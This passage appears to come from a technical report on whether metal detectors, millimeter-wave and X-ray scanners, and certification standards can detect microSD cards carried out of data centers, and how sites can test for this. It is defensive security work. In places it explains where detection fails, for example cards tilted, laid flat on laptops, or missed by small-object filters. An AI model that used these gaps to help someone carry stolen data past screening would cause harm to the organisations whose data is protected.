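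Metal also makes the card brighter than skin. The copper's thinness, which greatly weakens its response in a metal detector, hardly matters here because current at 27 GHz flows in only the outer 0.4 µm or so, and a 20 µm layer is fifty times thicker than that. Gaps between traces also matter less than in a metal detector, because traces separated by much less than a wavelength can reflect together, like the perforated metal in a microwave oven door. Standard values for the electrical properties of skin imply that it reflects about 45 percent of the power at 27 GHz and about a third at 75 GHz, so solid copper would look two to three times as bright as the skin around it.

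Where plastic faces the scanner, the effects are weaker. With a refractive index of about 2, typical for this sort of plastic, the surface reflects 11 percent of the power. The rest of the wave enters the card and slows down. If the whole card were plastic, the round trip through it would add the equivalent of 2 mm of air, making the skin behind appear 1 mm farther away. A real card would return a mixture of reflections, because its silicon dies and copper layers also reflect some of the wave as it passes through.

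Edges add a third kind of contrast. A cell that is half card and half skin combines the reflections from both. At 75 GHz, a 1 mm step between the two surfaces puts the reflections half a cycle apart, so they partly cancel and leave a dark line around the card. This line is an unreliable feature because pocket lining between the card and skin changes the size of the step.

The card's angle also matters. A flat piece of metal reflects like a mirror, and the shorter the wavelength, the narrower the reflected beam. At 27 GHz, a 15 mm plate tilted by 22 degrees returns almost nothing to the antenna that illuminated it. At 75 GHz, a tilt of 8 degrees has the same effect. Other antennas in the array can pick up the reflection, which is one advantage of panels with thousands of receivers. Even so, tests need to include tilted cards here too.

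### Seams, folds and sweat

At 24–30 GHz, reflections from skin and concealed objects dominate the signal, according to *Ultra-Wideband Radar and Wireless Human Sensing* (2020). But a card disturbs the signal so little that even a weak reflection from clothing can look like one.

The overlapping layers in a jeans seam add perhaps 3 mm of cloth. Dense cotton has a refractive index of about 1.3, so the extra cloth lengthens the round trip by the equivalent of 1.8 mm of air, close to the 2 mm for 1 mm of plastic. A fold in a shirt has a similar effect, and it moves whenever the person does, so software cannot learn where to expect it.

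Sweat produces a reflection instead of a delay. Water reflects slightly more strongly than skin at these frequencies, returning nearly 60 percent of the power at 27 GHz. A damp patch of shirt hanging a few millimeters from the body therefore forms a second reflecting surface in front of the skin, as a card in a pocket does. The metal jeans button from the metal detector calculations, 17 mm across, also reflects as well as a microSD card and covers more area.

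A 70–80 GHz scanner has about eight times as many cells on the card as a 24–30 GHz one, but it also picks up more of the clothing in front of the card. McMakin and colleagues report that lower frequencies get through layered clothes better and that clothing reflects less of them, which keeps clutter out of the image.

The body creates false features in the image. Waves that bounce twice, for example between an arm and the chest, take a longer path and show up in the wrong place. Smooth skin that slopes away from the antennas, as at the shoulders, reflects waves elsewhere and leaves dark areas. The laboratory reduced the double-bounce problem with circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. One bounce reverses the rotation and a second restores it, so a receiver that accepts only the reversed rotation rejects most double bounces. The images were very sharp, but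 they were of a bare mannequin, so they don't show how much clutter clothing would add.

### Why the waves stop at the skin

Skin contains a lot of water, whose molecules absorb energy as the wave's electric field turns them back and forth. The power that enters the skin falls to about a third within 0.5 mm at 27 GHz and within 0.2 mm at 75 GHz. At 27 GHz, a wave that crossed 5 mm of tissue and came back would have roughly a billionth of its original power, even before counting reflection at the surface.

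A millimeter-wave scanner images only the outside of the body because tissue strongly absorbs millimeter waves. It has to measure the front and back separately, and no improvement in antennas or software would let it detect an object inside the body. That requires a wave that tissue absorbs much less, such as an X-ray.

### The shadow of a card in an X-ray image

A narrow beam of X-rays weakens by the same fraction in each equal thickness of a material:

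I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity going in, I the intensity coming out, x the thickness and μ the attenuation coefficient. *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996) lists μ divided by density, so multiplying by density gives μ. The values below are for 60 keV (thousand electron volts), a moderate energy for security X-rays. Real X-ray tubes emit a wide range of energies, so these values are estimates.

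For copper, the NIST tables list 1.593 cm²/g and a density of 8.96 g/cm³, so μ is 14.3 per centimeter. The 20 µm copper layer from the metal detector calculations then gives

μx = 14.3 × 0.002 = 0.029,

which means that it removes 2.8 percent of the beam. For silicon, μ is 0.3207 × 2.33 = 0.75 per centimeter. Sixteen dies thinned to about 30 µm each make a stack 0.5 mm thick, with μx = 0.037, and remove 3.7 percent. Together the copper and silicon remove 6.4 percent. The plastic adds another percent or two.

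Silicon barely affects a metal detector, but it contributes more than half of a card's X-ray shadow. A 2TB card should therefore look very slightly darker than a 64GB card, which has fewer dies and more plastic in the same space.

| Material in the beam | Share of 60 keV X-rays removed |
|---|---|
| microSD card, copper and silicon only | 6.4% |
| One layer of heavy denim | 0.9% |
| Laptop case, 2 mm of aluminum in total | 14% |
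| Ten copper layers of 20 µm in a circuit board | 25% |
| Torso, 20 cm of soft tissue | 98.7% |

The denim figure is based on an assumed weight of 475 grams per square meter and the tables' values for acrylic, which absorbs X-rays about as well as cotton. Seven layers of this denim would match the card. In a bag of clothes, the card should therefore stand out as a small, sharp-edged rectangle, unless zippers or other dense items overlap it.

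A card placed on a laptop still removes 6.4 percent of the X-rays that reach it, the same as 0.9 mm of extra aluminum or two to three more copper layers in a circuit board that already has ten. A laptop's image is full of changes in brightness of this size from chips, screws, brackets and battery cells, and many of them are rectangular.

### Color, extra views and tomography for bags

Bag scanners have three ways to separate an object from whatever surrounds it.

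Dual-energy scanners measure attenuation at a lower and a higher X-ray energy. Photoelectric absorption, in which an atom absorbs the whole X-ray photon, rises steeply with atomic number and falls quickly as the energy increases. Scattering depends mostly on how much material is in the way. The ratio of the two measurements therefore indicates the type of material, largely regardless of its thickness. The ratio of tabulated attenuation values at 60 keV to those at 100 keV is 1.15 for polyethylene, 1.2 for soft tissue, 1.6 for aluminum, 1.7 for silicon and 3.5 for copper. Software turns the ratio into a color, usually orange for organic material, green for materials in between and blue for metals.

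For the copper and silicon in the card, the ratio is about 2.2. This distinguishes the card from clothes, paper and food, but helps little in telling it from other electronics, because a circuit board's mix of copper, glass and plastic falls in the same range. The color of such a thin object is also unreliable. The card removes about 6.4 percent of the beam at 60 keV and 2.9 percent at 100 keV, so if each measurement is off by half a percentage point, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9.

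A second view from another angle helps when objects overlap by chance. A card 10 cm above a laptop shifts by 10 cm relative to it between views 45 degrees apart, so it may appear on its own in one of them. A card lying on the laptop, 1 mm from the nearest part, shifts by only about 1 mm. An edge-on view would in principle be much better, because the beam crosses 11 mm of card instead of 1 mm and loses more than half its intensity along a thin line. But if the card is flat against a laptop, that beam would also pass through the laptop from side to side, and little of it would emerge.

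Computed tomography (CT) takes views from all around the bag and calculates the attenuation coefficient, μ, in each small block, or voxel, of its volume. The card can then be compared with its surroundings without interference from material above and below it. Averaged over its thickness, the card has a μ of about 0.8 per centimeter, close to that of solid aluminum and about four times that of water. A card that casts only a faint shadow in an ordinary X-ray image therefore gives a strong signal in CT when it is next to air or cloth.

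Of the three methods, only tomography can help much with a thin card lying flat against other electronics, and only if the voxels are small enough. With 1 mm voxels, the card fills about 165 of them, which form a separate layer if the card lines up with the grid. With 2 mm voxels, it spans about 40, each half card and half laptop or air. Dense metal nearby also causes streaks in the calculated volume, which can cross a layer this thin. Having people take laptops and chargers out of their bags gives much of the same benefit with a simpler machine, because it leaves fewer circuit boards that could obscure the card.

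### Transmission and backscatter scanners for people

X-ray body scanners come in two types that work quite differently, and a buyer can't tell from the label "X-ray scanner" on a data sheet which type it describes.

Of the body scanners discussed here, only a transmission scanner, which has its source and detectors on opposite sides of the person, can show objects deep inside the body. At 60 keV, soft tissue has a μ of 0.22 per centimeter, so a torso 20 cm thick lets through 1.3 percent of the beam. The card removes 6.4 percent of that remainder, as much as 3 mm of tissue would. Ribs, gas pockets and the body's curves all cause larger changes.

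Raising the energy gets more X-rays through the body but weakens the card's shadow. At 100 keV the torso passes 2.8 percent of the X-rays, about twice as much as at the lower energy, while the card removes only 2.9 percent of those that reach it, less than half as much. A machine designed to image a whole torso may therefore not be ideal for finding thin electronics.

Random variation in the number of X-rays also limits detection. If N X-rays reach the detectors behind the card, the count typically varies by √N. For a 6.4 percent shadow to stand five standard deviations above that noise, N has to be about 6,000 over the card's whole area. The source must send nearly half a million X-rays toward that area for that many to get through the torso. By a rough calculation, these scanners can do so at the low doses they use. Anatomy is the harder obstacle, because a longer exposure reduces the noise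 but doesn't remove the shadows of the ribs.

A backscatter scanner sweeps a thin X-ray beam across the person and counts the X-rays that bounce back to detectors on the same side as the source. Tissue scatters X-rays well, so the body looks bright, while metal absorbs them and looks dark. The X-rays penetrate clothing, but half of the signal from the body comes from its outermost 1.5 cm, and an object 5 cm deep affects only the tenth of the signal that comes from that depth or deeper. A backscatter scanner therefore mainly shows what people carry on the outside of their bodies, as a millimeter-wave scanner does.

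Backscatter has an advantage over transmission for a card on the outside of the body. The X-rays cross the card twice, and they lose energy when they scatter, which makes them easier to absorb on the way out. A 60 keV X-ray that scatters straight back has about 49 keV left. Based on the tabulated values for 60 and 50 keV, the card blocks about 15 percent of the signal from the skin behind it. Scattering from the card offsets part of that loss, but the remaining contrast may exceed the 6.4 percent of a transmission image, and the ribs and organs behind the card add much less clutter. The sharpness of the card in the image depends on the width of the beam.

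Rohde & Schwarz, which sells the competing technology, argues in *Security through technology* that X-ray body scanners miss many objects because the objects look transparent in the image. This overstates the problem for memory cards, which are faint in X-rays but not transparent. The argument is stronger for thin plastic that contains no silicon or metal.

### From a signal to an alarm

These calculations show that a card changes what every scanner described here measures, as long as the waves can reach it. They don't predict whether software will flag the change or a person looking at a screen will notice it.

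A measurable signal may not be enough to find a card, because the area to search is so large. An adult has about 1.8 square meters of skin, or roughly 11,000 patches the size of a microSD card. If a site accepted false alarms on 5 percent of the people it scans, software that judged each patch separately could wrongly flag only about one patch in 220,000. If the ordinary variation between patches followed a bell curve, the card would have to stand out by more than four standard deviations. The real requirement is stricter, because seams, buttons and damp cloth produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve would.

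Software designers can ease the problem by setting the algorithm to ignore anything below a certain size. That may be sensible for an airport looking for guns and explosives, but the software would then discard a memory card however clearly the antennas had registered it. Rohde & Schwarz's April 2026 brochure, *QPS201 Quick Personnel Security Scanners*, lists separate software for aviation, for prisons and for protecting company assets, and the sensitivity of the asset-protection version is adjustable. Two of these scanners with the same hardware specification could therefore give opposite results for the same card in the same pocket.

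Image quality and recognition also need separate tests. NIST's *Sensing and Imaging of concealed objects* describes laboratory standards for the image quality of X-ray and millimeter-wave systems, and separate research on how recognition software copes with images that differ in quality from those used to train it. NIST is developing tools that warn when image quality differs in this way. A scanner can meet its resolution figure and still run software that has never processed an image of a memory card. With bag scanners and transmission body scanners, recognition is often uncertain too because it depends on an operator, who may have only a few seconds to notice a faint rectangle.

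## What certification tests require machines to find

None of the public American standards for metal detectors described here requires a machine to find a memory card. In the newest standard for portals, the smallest class of objects covers short knives and .22 caliber rounds. The smallest test object in the standard for wands is an aluminum sphere 6 mm across. A certificate shows that a machine found objects like these under set conditions, so a buyer who wants to detect cards needs a separate test. The standards help in designing that test because they describe how to locate a portal's weakest point and how many passes to make there.

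### The 2003 portal standard

*Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003) sets out a complete test. It is Standard 0601.02 of the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The standard has three size classes, and a manufacturer can have a portal tested for any of them, each at its own sensitivity setting.

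| Class | Replicas the portal must find | Personal items it should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Handgun, in three metals | Coins, belt buckle, eyeglasses, keys, cigarette pack, watch |
| Medium | Knife, in two metals | Belt buckle, eyeglasses |
| Small | Handcuff key in two metals, non-magnetic stainless steel knife, No. 2 Phillips screwdriver bit | None |

Each replica sits inside a block with mounting holes, which let testers fix it in up to nine orientations. A robot carries the block through the portal in a straight line at 1 m/s, then moves it 5 cm and makes another pass, until it has covered a grid 40 cm wide that runs from 5 to 180 cm above the floor. The grid has 324 positions, so each replica may need up to 2,916 passes. The portal must alarm on every pass, and the testers record which object, position and orientation gave the weakest signal.

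The robot then repeats this worst case at 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s. Finally, it makes 50 passes in a row at 1 m/s, with at most 5 seconds between them and no change in sensitivity. The portal fails if it misses even once.

The most useful feature of this test is that it looks for the worst case first, because a test at waist height in the middle of the portal could overstate how well the portal detects objects. The robot's main drawback is that it carries the object through empty air, while a real card passes through next to a body that produces its own signal. The portal must also stay silent when a person without any metal walks through, but the procedure describes only one such walk.

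### What 50 alarms in 50 passes prove

Paulter writes that the result of the 50 passes can also be called a detection probability of 100 percent. Fifty passes can't prove that much. If the true detection probability at the weakest position is p, the chance of 50 alarms in a row is p⁵⁰. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942.

A perfect score therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the portal detects the object on at least about 94 percent of passes. A portal that misses one pass in 50 would still get a perfect score 36 percent of the time, and one that misses one in 20 would get one about 8 percent of the time. If a manufacturer could repeat the test ten times and report only the best result, the portal that misses one in 20 would have a 55 percent chance of passing, so buyers need to know how many attempts were made to get a certificate.

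The calculation also assumes that the 50 passes represent the conditions at a real checkpoint. Identical passes by a robot mostly test whether the electronics respond consistently. They show little about how the result would change with a different person, pair of shoes or building.

Paulter describes a much shorter field test for checking portals after installation. A person with no other metal carries each test object through the portal three times, at speeds from about 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. Three alarms in three passes are consistent with a true detection probability as low as 37 percent. The test can catch a broken portal or a badly wrong setting, but it can't confirm that the portal still performs as well as it did in the laboratory.

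### Why the smallest class has no limit on false alarms from belts

To test whether a portal ignores personal metal, the robot carries the ordinary items through on a plastic frame. The belt buckle is a ring of stainless steel rod about 5 cm across, and the coins are two each of the American penny, nickel, dime and quarter. The portal must alarm on no more than 5 of 25 passes, at the same setting at which it found the weapons. This limit is loose because a portal that just meets it could have a true alarm rate as high as about 38 percent.

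Even this requirement covers only the large and medium classes, so a portal can pass the test for handcuff keys even if it alarms on every belt buckle, coin and wristwatch. That makes sense in a prison, where guards can control what inmates wear, but data center employees wear their own clothes.

A site that wants to find memory cards would need at least the sensitivity of the small class, and for that class the standard doesn't cover false alarms from personal metal. The same portal may also be certified for the large class, with a good result on coins and buckles, but that result came from a lower sensitivity setting and doesn't apply once technicians raise it.

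### The current portal standard

ASTM, an American organization that publishes voluntary technical standards, defines eight size classes in its *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022), designated F3566-22. Size 1 covers very large steel handguns and parts of bombs. Sizes 2 and 3 cover smaller handguns, and Sizes 4 to 8 mostly cover progressively shorter knives. Size 7 also includes screwdriver bits, and Size 8 includes .22 caliber rounds. The standard lists prisons as the typical setting for Sizes 7 and 8.

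The definition of Size 8 includes "similarly sized objects", which a buyer could easily take to include a memory card. A .22 round isn't much longer than a microSD card, but it contains a few grams of solid metal. The unbroken copper disc used as the favorable model of a card in the metal detector calculations weighs 20 milligrams. Ely and Barry (2020), in *Test Objects for the Accurate and Reproducible Evaluation*, explain that testing every possible threat is unrealistic, so each test object has to represent a class of threats. A bullet or knife blade poorly represents a memory card, which is mostly plastic and silicon.

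The detection requirement is an average probability of at least 95 percent, shown with 95 percent confidence, at 1 m/s. The older NIJ standard requires an alarm at every test position. With the default 5 cm spacing, a portal of the minimum size has about 520 positions. If it never alarmed at 20 of them and always alarmed at the other 500, it would still average 96 percent. The NIJ rule therefore gives better protection against an insider, who can carry a small object anywhere on the body.

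ASTM's shorter procedure grew out of research at NIST, which found that a person's speed, path, height and build can change a portal's alarm signal. A test covering every combination of object, orientation, entry point, speed and path would have taken almost 9,000 hours. *Development of test methods* (Paulter, 2020) called exhaustive testing prohibitively expensive and slow. The researchers found that a baseline test needed only one straight path at one speed and six objects, each in its least detectable orientation, which cut the time to 66 hours.

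ASTM requires the false alarm rate with personal items to be below 15 percent, again with 95 percent confidence, at the same sensitivity setting as in the detection test. But the standard defines such items only for Sizes 1 to 3, the handgun classes. It also requires a portal to recover quickly enough to screen 50 people a minute for Sizes 1 and 2 and 25 a minute for Sizes 3 and 4. It sets no minimum for the smaller sizes.

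For every class, a portal at the setting used for detection may alarm on at most 1 percent of passes by a person without metal or by a simulated body. By the exact calculation, 299 passes in a row without an alarm would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that a portal meets this limit.

A portal that passes the body test will probably miss an unbroken memory card at its certified setting, unless it can separate the card's signal from the body's. The simulated body has a conductivity of about 0.8 S/m, three times that of the salt water in the earlier torso estimate. By the same simple formula, a torso-sized sphere of this material gives a signal about 40 times that of the card.

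### Why wand tests use spheres

Flat test objects cause trouble with wands because the wand's field is simple and the signal depends strongly on the object's angle. NIST reports that turning an object by as little as five degrees could make it undetectable, especially a thin one such as a razor blade. A memory card is also thin and flat.

The older method tested each replica in its least detectable orientation. If the replica was a few degrees off, the wand could alarm, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the wand could find the object at its hardest angle. *Spherical Test Objects for Hand-held Metal Detector Characterization* (Paulter, Larson and Ely, 2018) therefore proposed testing wands with spheres. A sphere is the same from every direction, so turning it can't change the result, whether a tester does so carelessly or a manufacturer does so to get a better result.

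ASTM's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Hand-Held Metal Detectors* (F3278-20, 2020) uses this idea and sets a test distance for each class. The table combines those distances with the sphere diameters from ASTM (2020).

| Class | Objects it represents | Aluminum sphere | Steel sphere | Distance from wand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Handguns | 40 mm | 25 mm | 8 cm |
| Medium | Knives with blades over 7.5 cm | 15 mm | 12 mm | 4 cm |
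| Small | Shorter knives, handcuff keys, handgun rounds | 9 mm | 7 mm | 2 cm |
| Very small | Razor blades, hypodermic needles | 6 mm | 4 mm | 0.5 cm |

The steel spheres are smaller because steel also magnetizes and is easier to detect. (NIST's 2019 account of the research gives somewhat different diameters, including 70 mm of aluminum for the large class.)

Comparing a card with the smallest aluminum sphere shows roughly how well a certified wand can detect it. By the earlier metal detector formulas, the unbroken card facing the wand would give about 2.5 times the sphere's signal at 100 kHz. A card whose only useful metal was its eight contacts would give less than a hundredth of the sphere's signal. A wand that barely passes the very small class could therefore detect some cards easily and miss others completely.

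ASTM's test distance of 0.5 cm also makes the test easier to pass. With a coil 4 cm in radius, the signal from an object 3 cm away is only about a quarter of the signal at 0.5 cm. *Hand-Held Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003) set a distance of 3 cm for the very small class, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older standard measured from the middle of the sensor and ASTM measures from the surface of the wand. Still, a guard who sweeps the wand a few centimeters from someone's clothes is working well outside ASTM's test distance.

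Wands have to reach the same 95 percent detection probability as portals. ASTM gives a formula for the minimum number of passes:

N = z² · p / (1 − p)

Here p is the required probability, and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. For p = 0.95 the formula gives 51.4, which rounds up to 52. The exact calculation, which finds the smallest N for which 0.95ᴺ is no more than 5 percent, gives 59. ASTM's formula comes from an approximation that requires slightly too few passes, and 52 alarms in 52 passes support a detection probability of only about 94.4 percent. The difference matters little in practice, because the procedure also calls for at least ten passes at each position across the wand.

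The wand standard has no test with belts or coins. Its only false alarm test is done with the wand half a meter from a large steel plate. The previous edition also limited false alarms on a metal-free torso to 5 percent, but the 2020 edition dropped that requirement, so a manufacturer could certify a wand at a sensitivity where it alarms on bare skin.

The three standards compare as follows.

| Requirement | Paulter, portals | ASTM, portals | ASTM, wands |
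|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 of 50 at the weakest point | Average of at least 95% | Average of at least 95% |
| Alarms on personal items | At most 5 in 25, large and medium classes only | Below 15%, Sizes 1–3 only | No test |
| Alarms on a person without metal | None | At most 1% | No test |

### Mapping a portal where it stands

A portal may perform differently at the site than in the laboratory because its surroundings also affect it. ASTM's committee on the nuclear fuel cycle addressed this in a set of practices for portals inside nuclear plants, where insiders are a major concern, as they are in data centers. C1269 covers setting the operational sensitivity, C1270 covers mapping the portal, and C1309 covers evaluating its performance.

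ASTM C1270 (1997) describes how to find the path through a portal where detection is weakest and the orientation in which a metal test object is hardest to detect. This produces a map of detection sensitivity for one portal in one place, including the effects of the building and its wiring. Staff then use the weakest path when they adjust the sensitivity and test performance. If they move the portal or install a steel door beside it, they need a new map.

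These practices do not specify what a portal should find. In C1309, ASTM (1997) leaves the test objects to the regulatory authority and sets no performance level. A nuclear plant's regulator can make this choice, but a data center operator that follows C1270 has to make it alone. The method would work with a memory card as the test object if the portal can detect the card at all.

### Standards for X-ray and millimeter-wave images

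The public standards for imaging scanners mostly test image quality. NIST distinguishes this kind of laboratory test from threat-based testing, in which people try to find real objects in realistic situations. Laboratory tests are easier to repeat and make it possible to compare machines. Threat-based tests estimate the probability of finding a particular object, but the result depends on the operators' skill, and a good estimate requires a lot of data.

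ASTM F792, the standard for baggage X-ray machines, uses test pieces with features such as thin wires and steps of different thickness. A machine that shows the thin wires well may also show an object as faint as a memory card. But the person viewing a test piece knows what to look for and where, unlike an operator at a checkpoint.

ANSI N42.59, to which NIST made key contributions, serves a similar purpose for the millimeter-wave scanners used at airports. It measures image quality, so a good result doesn't show whether the recognition software would flag a memory card.

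European airports rely on a separate certification system, in which the European Civil Aviation Conference coordinates tests of body scanners and other equipment. It publishes a list of the models that meet EU standards, but the detailed detection requirements are classified. They concern threats to aircraft, so a buyer can't assume that they cover memory cards.

The United Kingdom has a test method for discriminative metal detection, which aims to detect large weapons while letting people keep their phones and keys. A portal that does well in this test may be a poor choice for a data center, because a portal designed not to alarm on a phone will almost certainly miss a memory card, and the phone is itself a storage device.

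### Writing a test for a memory card

The standards allow sites to run their own tests. ASTM encourages organizations to add requirements to the baseline for portals. The wand standard has an appendix for testing objects that aren't spheres. The appendix lets the user choose which orientations to test and calls for at least ten passes at each combination of orientation and position. NIST also recommends testing hand-worn detectors against any specific threats that concern an agency.

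To choose a test card, the site should first buy several models and measure them, because the signal can differ so much between cards. Both portal standards require an output for the strength of the detection signal as well as the alarm, so the site can rank the cards even if none sets off the alarm. The site should use the card with the weakest signal as the test object and keep several samples of it for later tests. A USB stick or a larger drive needs a separate test.

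Technicians next map the portal's sensitivity to the card, in the style of C1270. They pass the card through the installed portal on a plastic pole, at different heights and distances from the panels and in three perpendicular orientations. If the signal is lost in the noise even at the best position, they can stop, because more passes would only confirm the failure.

If the portal registers the card, volunteers should carry it at the weakest positions on the map. The nine body locations in the NIJ standard, from the ankles to the top of the head, are a good starting list. Testing each location in three orientations gives 27 combinations, and 59 passes for each would total almost 1,600. Making a few passes for every combination and concentrating the remaining passes on the weakest two or three is more practical.

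The required number of passes depends on the detection probability the site wants to show and how many misses it will accept. The table gives the exact numbers for 95 percent confidence.

| Detection probability to show | Passes with no misses | Passes with at most 1 miss | Passes with at most 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

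A test that allows no misses is short but often rejects good machines. A portal that detects the card on 99 percent of passes has only a 55 percent chance of passing a test that requires 59 alarms in a row. If the test uses 124 passes and allows two misses, that chance rises to 87 percent, and passing is equally strong evidence of reliable detection. The site should fix the number of passes and allowed misses in advance and count every attempt, because reporting only the best of several tests can make a machine look more reliable than it is.

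The passes should come from as many different people as possible, wearing what employees will wear after divestment. Each volunteer should go through once with the card and once without it, in random order, and the guard should not know which pass is which. Suppose 59 volunteers all set off the alarm with the card, but 40 of them also set it off without the card. Only the other 19 provide evidence that the portal responds to the card. Nineteen alarms in 19 passes support a detection probability of at least 85 percent, and only for people who don't set off the alarm without the card.

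Volunteers may dress more carefully than usual, so the site also needs to measure the false alarm rate during ordinary shifts. If 50 of 500 departing employees set off the alarm, the true rate is probably between 8 and 13 percent. The sensitivity must be the same for this count and the detection test, so if managers find the rate too high and ask for a less sensitive setting, the volunteers have to repeat the detection test.

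The same design works for the other machines with a few changes. For a body scanner, the site should record the software version and repeat the test after every update, since an update can change which objects the software ignores. For bag X-rays, testers should place bags containing a card among ordinary bags during normal work, so that the result also reflects how attentive the operator is. For every machine, the site should count separately how often the machine alarmed and how often guards found the card.

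## Laboratory tests and manufacturers' claims for small electronics

No published independent test appears to have measured how often any of these machines detects a microSD card carried on a person. The closest results come from prisons, where officers search for phones and SIM cards, and from research on how airport screeners read X-ray images of bags. Several manufacturers say their machines find memory cards or USB sticks, but the statements described below do not include a detection probability or a false alarm rate.

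### Phone detectors in prisons

*Test and Evaluation of Hand-Held Cell Phone Detection Devices* (Russo and Shaffer, 2015) reports tests of four handheld devices at a state prison in Chester, Pennsylvania. Russo and Shaffer hid smartphones and cheap prepaid phones in four kinds of container, with the phone off, on standby or in a call. Two of the devices detect a phone's radio signal, so they cannot find a memory card, which never transmits. The other two can detect a phone that is switched off and might in principle respond to a card.

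One of those two was the MantaRay, a ferromagnetic wand. The other, the Orion 2.4, was a nonlinear junction detector, which sends a radio signal and detects signals that return at multiples of its frequency. The junctions inside computer chips return such signals even without power, and rusty metal can too. Corrections Today (2016), the magazine of the American Correctional Association, gave these results for searches of prison cells.

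| Device | Range | Alarms on hidden phones | Alarms on authorized electronics | Alarms on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear junction detector | 0–18 cm | 94% | 33% | 28% |
| Ferromagnetic wand | 3–20 cm | 56% | 38% | 76% |

The ferromagnetic wand had a higher alarm rate for harmless non-electronic items than for phones. The test was unfair to the wand, which is meant for searching people, because prison cells contain a lot of steel, but the result is still a useful check on the advertising. Schober, in *Methods for Detecting Deactivated Cell Phones*, writes that ferromagnetic detectors from Berkeley Varitronics Systems, the wand's maker, don't trigger on jewelry, buckles or clothing studs. That can be true of brass and silver, but a steel buckle distorts the Earth's magnetic field just as the steel in a phone does.

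The article doesn't give the number of searches used to calculate each percentage. If the 56 percent came from 25 searches, the true rate could be from about 35 to 76 percent. With 100 searches, it could still be from 46 to 66 percent.

The junction detector did much better. It responds to semiconductors, and a memory card contains many of them, but the card must also pick up enough of the radio signal to return one. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so the traces in a card 15 mm long make a poor antenna. A phone has a much larger circuit board, so its response can't be used to predict how strongly a card would respond. Employees' access badges also contain a chip, with an antenna attached, so guards would have to collect badges before using such a detector on anyone. The detector may deserve a trial for secondary searches because it doesn't rely on finding metal.

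The prison's officers kept all four devices for 60 days after the formal test and dismissed both short-range ones. They disliked the false alarms, and they thought a thorough hand search would find a phone just as quickly as a device that works only within 20 cm. The second objection is weaker for a memory card, which is much easier to miss in a hand search than a phone.

A newer evaluation, *Cellphone Contraband Detection Using Portable Ferromagnetic Detectors in a Correctional Environment* (2024), comes closer to what a data center needs. CJTTEC, a testing center funded by the US Department of Justice, took two widely used ferromagnetic detectors to a prison in Salt Lake City. Testers hid items on different parts of the body and inside objects, then passed them through the detection area repeatedly. Officers then used the detectors in their daily work for 30 days. The evaluation covered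 detection of phones and small ferrous objects, false alarms, and how accurately the detectors located items. Only corrections and law enforcement professionals can get the results. A small steel object would also be easier for these detectors to find than a memory card, which may contain no steel.

It is technically possible to test independently whether ordinary metal detectors find small storage media. *A Measurement System for Characterizing the Detection Performance of Metal Detectors*, by Paulter, Larson and Pratt, describes equipment at NIST that measures whether portals and wands detect small metal objects, and over what range of walking speeds. A laboratory with such a system could test microSD cards as easily as spheres.

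### SIM cards and X-ray body scanners

Among the objects that prisons routinely look for, SIM cards are the most similar to microSD cards. A micro-SIM measures 15 by 12 mm, almost the same size as a microSD card, and has a similar patch of metal contacts. A SIM card contains one small chip, whereas a 2TB memory card contains a stack of large ones, so the SIM card should look fainter in an X-ray image.

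The British government reported in *Over 10,000 attempts to smuggle contraband thwarted by X-ray body scanners* that the 74 scanners in men's prisons in England and Wales had detected SIM cards, phones, chargers and drugs. A scanner that reliably detected a SIM card carried alone would probably detect a microSD card too. But smugglers may well carry SIM cards with phones, which are far easier to see, and the reported finds don't include items the scanners missed.

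Prisons in the Australian state of New South Wales carried out 392,300 X-ray body scans up to October 2023 (Barkworth, Chong and Howard, 2024, *Full body x-ray scanners at NSW correctional centres*). Even this many scans can't show what share of small items the operators catch, because a prison finds out about a missed item only if it turns up later.

*Full body x-ray scanners at NSW correctional centres* (Ross, Barkworth and Howard, 2024), a companion study with the same main title, drew on interviews with 10 officers and 11 inmates. The interviewees said metal objects and large items were easy to see, but small non-metallic items were hard to see, especially among the seams and fastenings of clothes. Both groups reported missed items and false alarms. A microSD card falls somewhere between these descriptions because it contains metal but is small and casts only a faint shadow.

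When an image was unclear, the officers compared it with an earlier scan of the same person, which helps to separate a new object from that person's anatomy. This technique would suit a data center well, because a site that scans people on the way in would have an earlier image of everyone who leaves. Ross and colleagues also heard that careful checking takes time and that people waiting get impatient.

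### What manufacturers say about memory cards

The most specific claim for data centers comes from Rohde & Schwarz, which says on its data center page that it has trained custom software for its QPS201 scanner to detect "data bearing devices such as USB sticks and SD cards". The claim covers only the QPS201, in which people stand still. It may not hold for the company's other scanner, the QPS Walk2000, which the company promotes for screening people as they walk through with their jackets on.

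According to the April 2022 white paper *Preventing loss, securing assets*, by Hägele, Baur and Walhöfer, the company scans people with and without target objects in its own laboratories and labels where each object is. A neural network learns from these images what sort of anomaly each object causes. The developers then freeze the network and install it in the scanners, so it doesn't keep learning from the people a customer scans.

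How well the software finds microSD cards therefore depends on its training images. If they contained many microSD cards, in many positions and under many kinds of clothing, the software could be good at finding them. The evidence for this is much weaker if the "SD cards" were full-size, because a full-size card is twice as thick as a microSD card and, at the scanner's resolution of 1.9 mm, fills about 210 cells instead of 46.

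Hägele and colleagues describe other customers that need to protect small items, including a cosmetics retailer, distributors of unreleased Blu-ray disks, and the Swiss Army, which uses the scanner at ammunition depots. A Blu-ray disk is 1.2 mm thick, about the same as a microSD card, so a scanner that finds disks can detect very flat objects, though a disk has almost 70 times the card's area. Cartridges are small, but they stick out several millimeters from the body.

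The white paper repeatedly mentions low false alarm rates without giving a number. That number matters for the remote checkpoint it describes, which the guarding company Securitas developed around the QPS201. A person empties their pockets on camera, and a guard at a distant control center checks the scan. If the scanner finds something, a mobile guard has to drive there and deal with it. With several checkpoints per guard, there would be strong pressure to choose a setting that rarely alarms.

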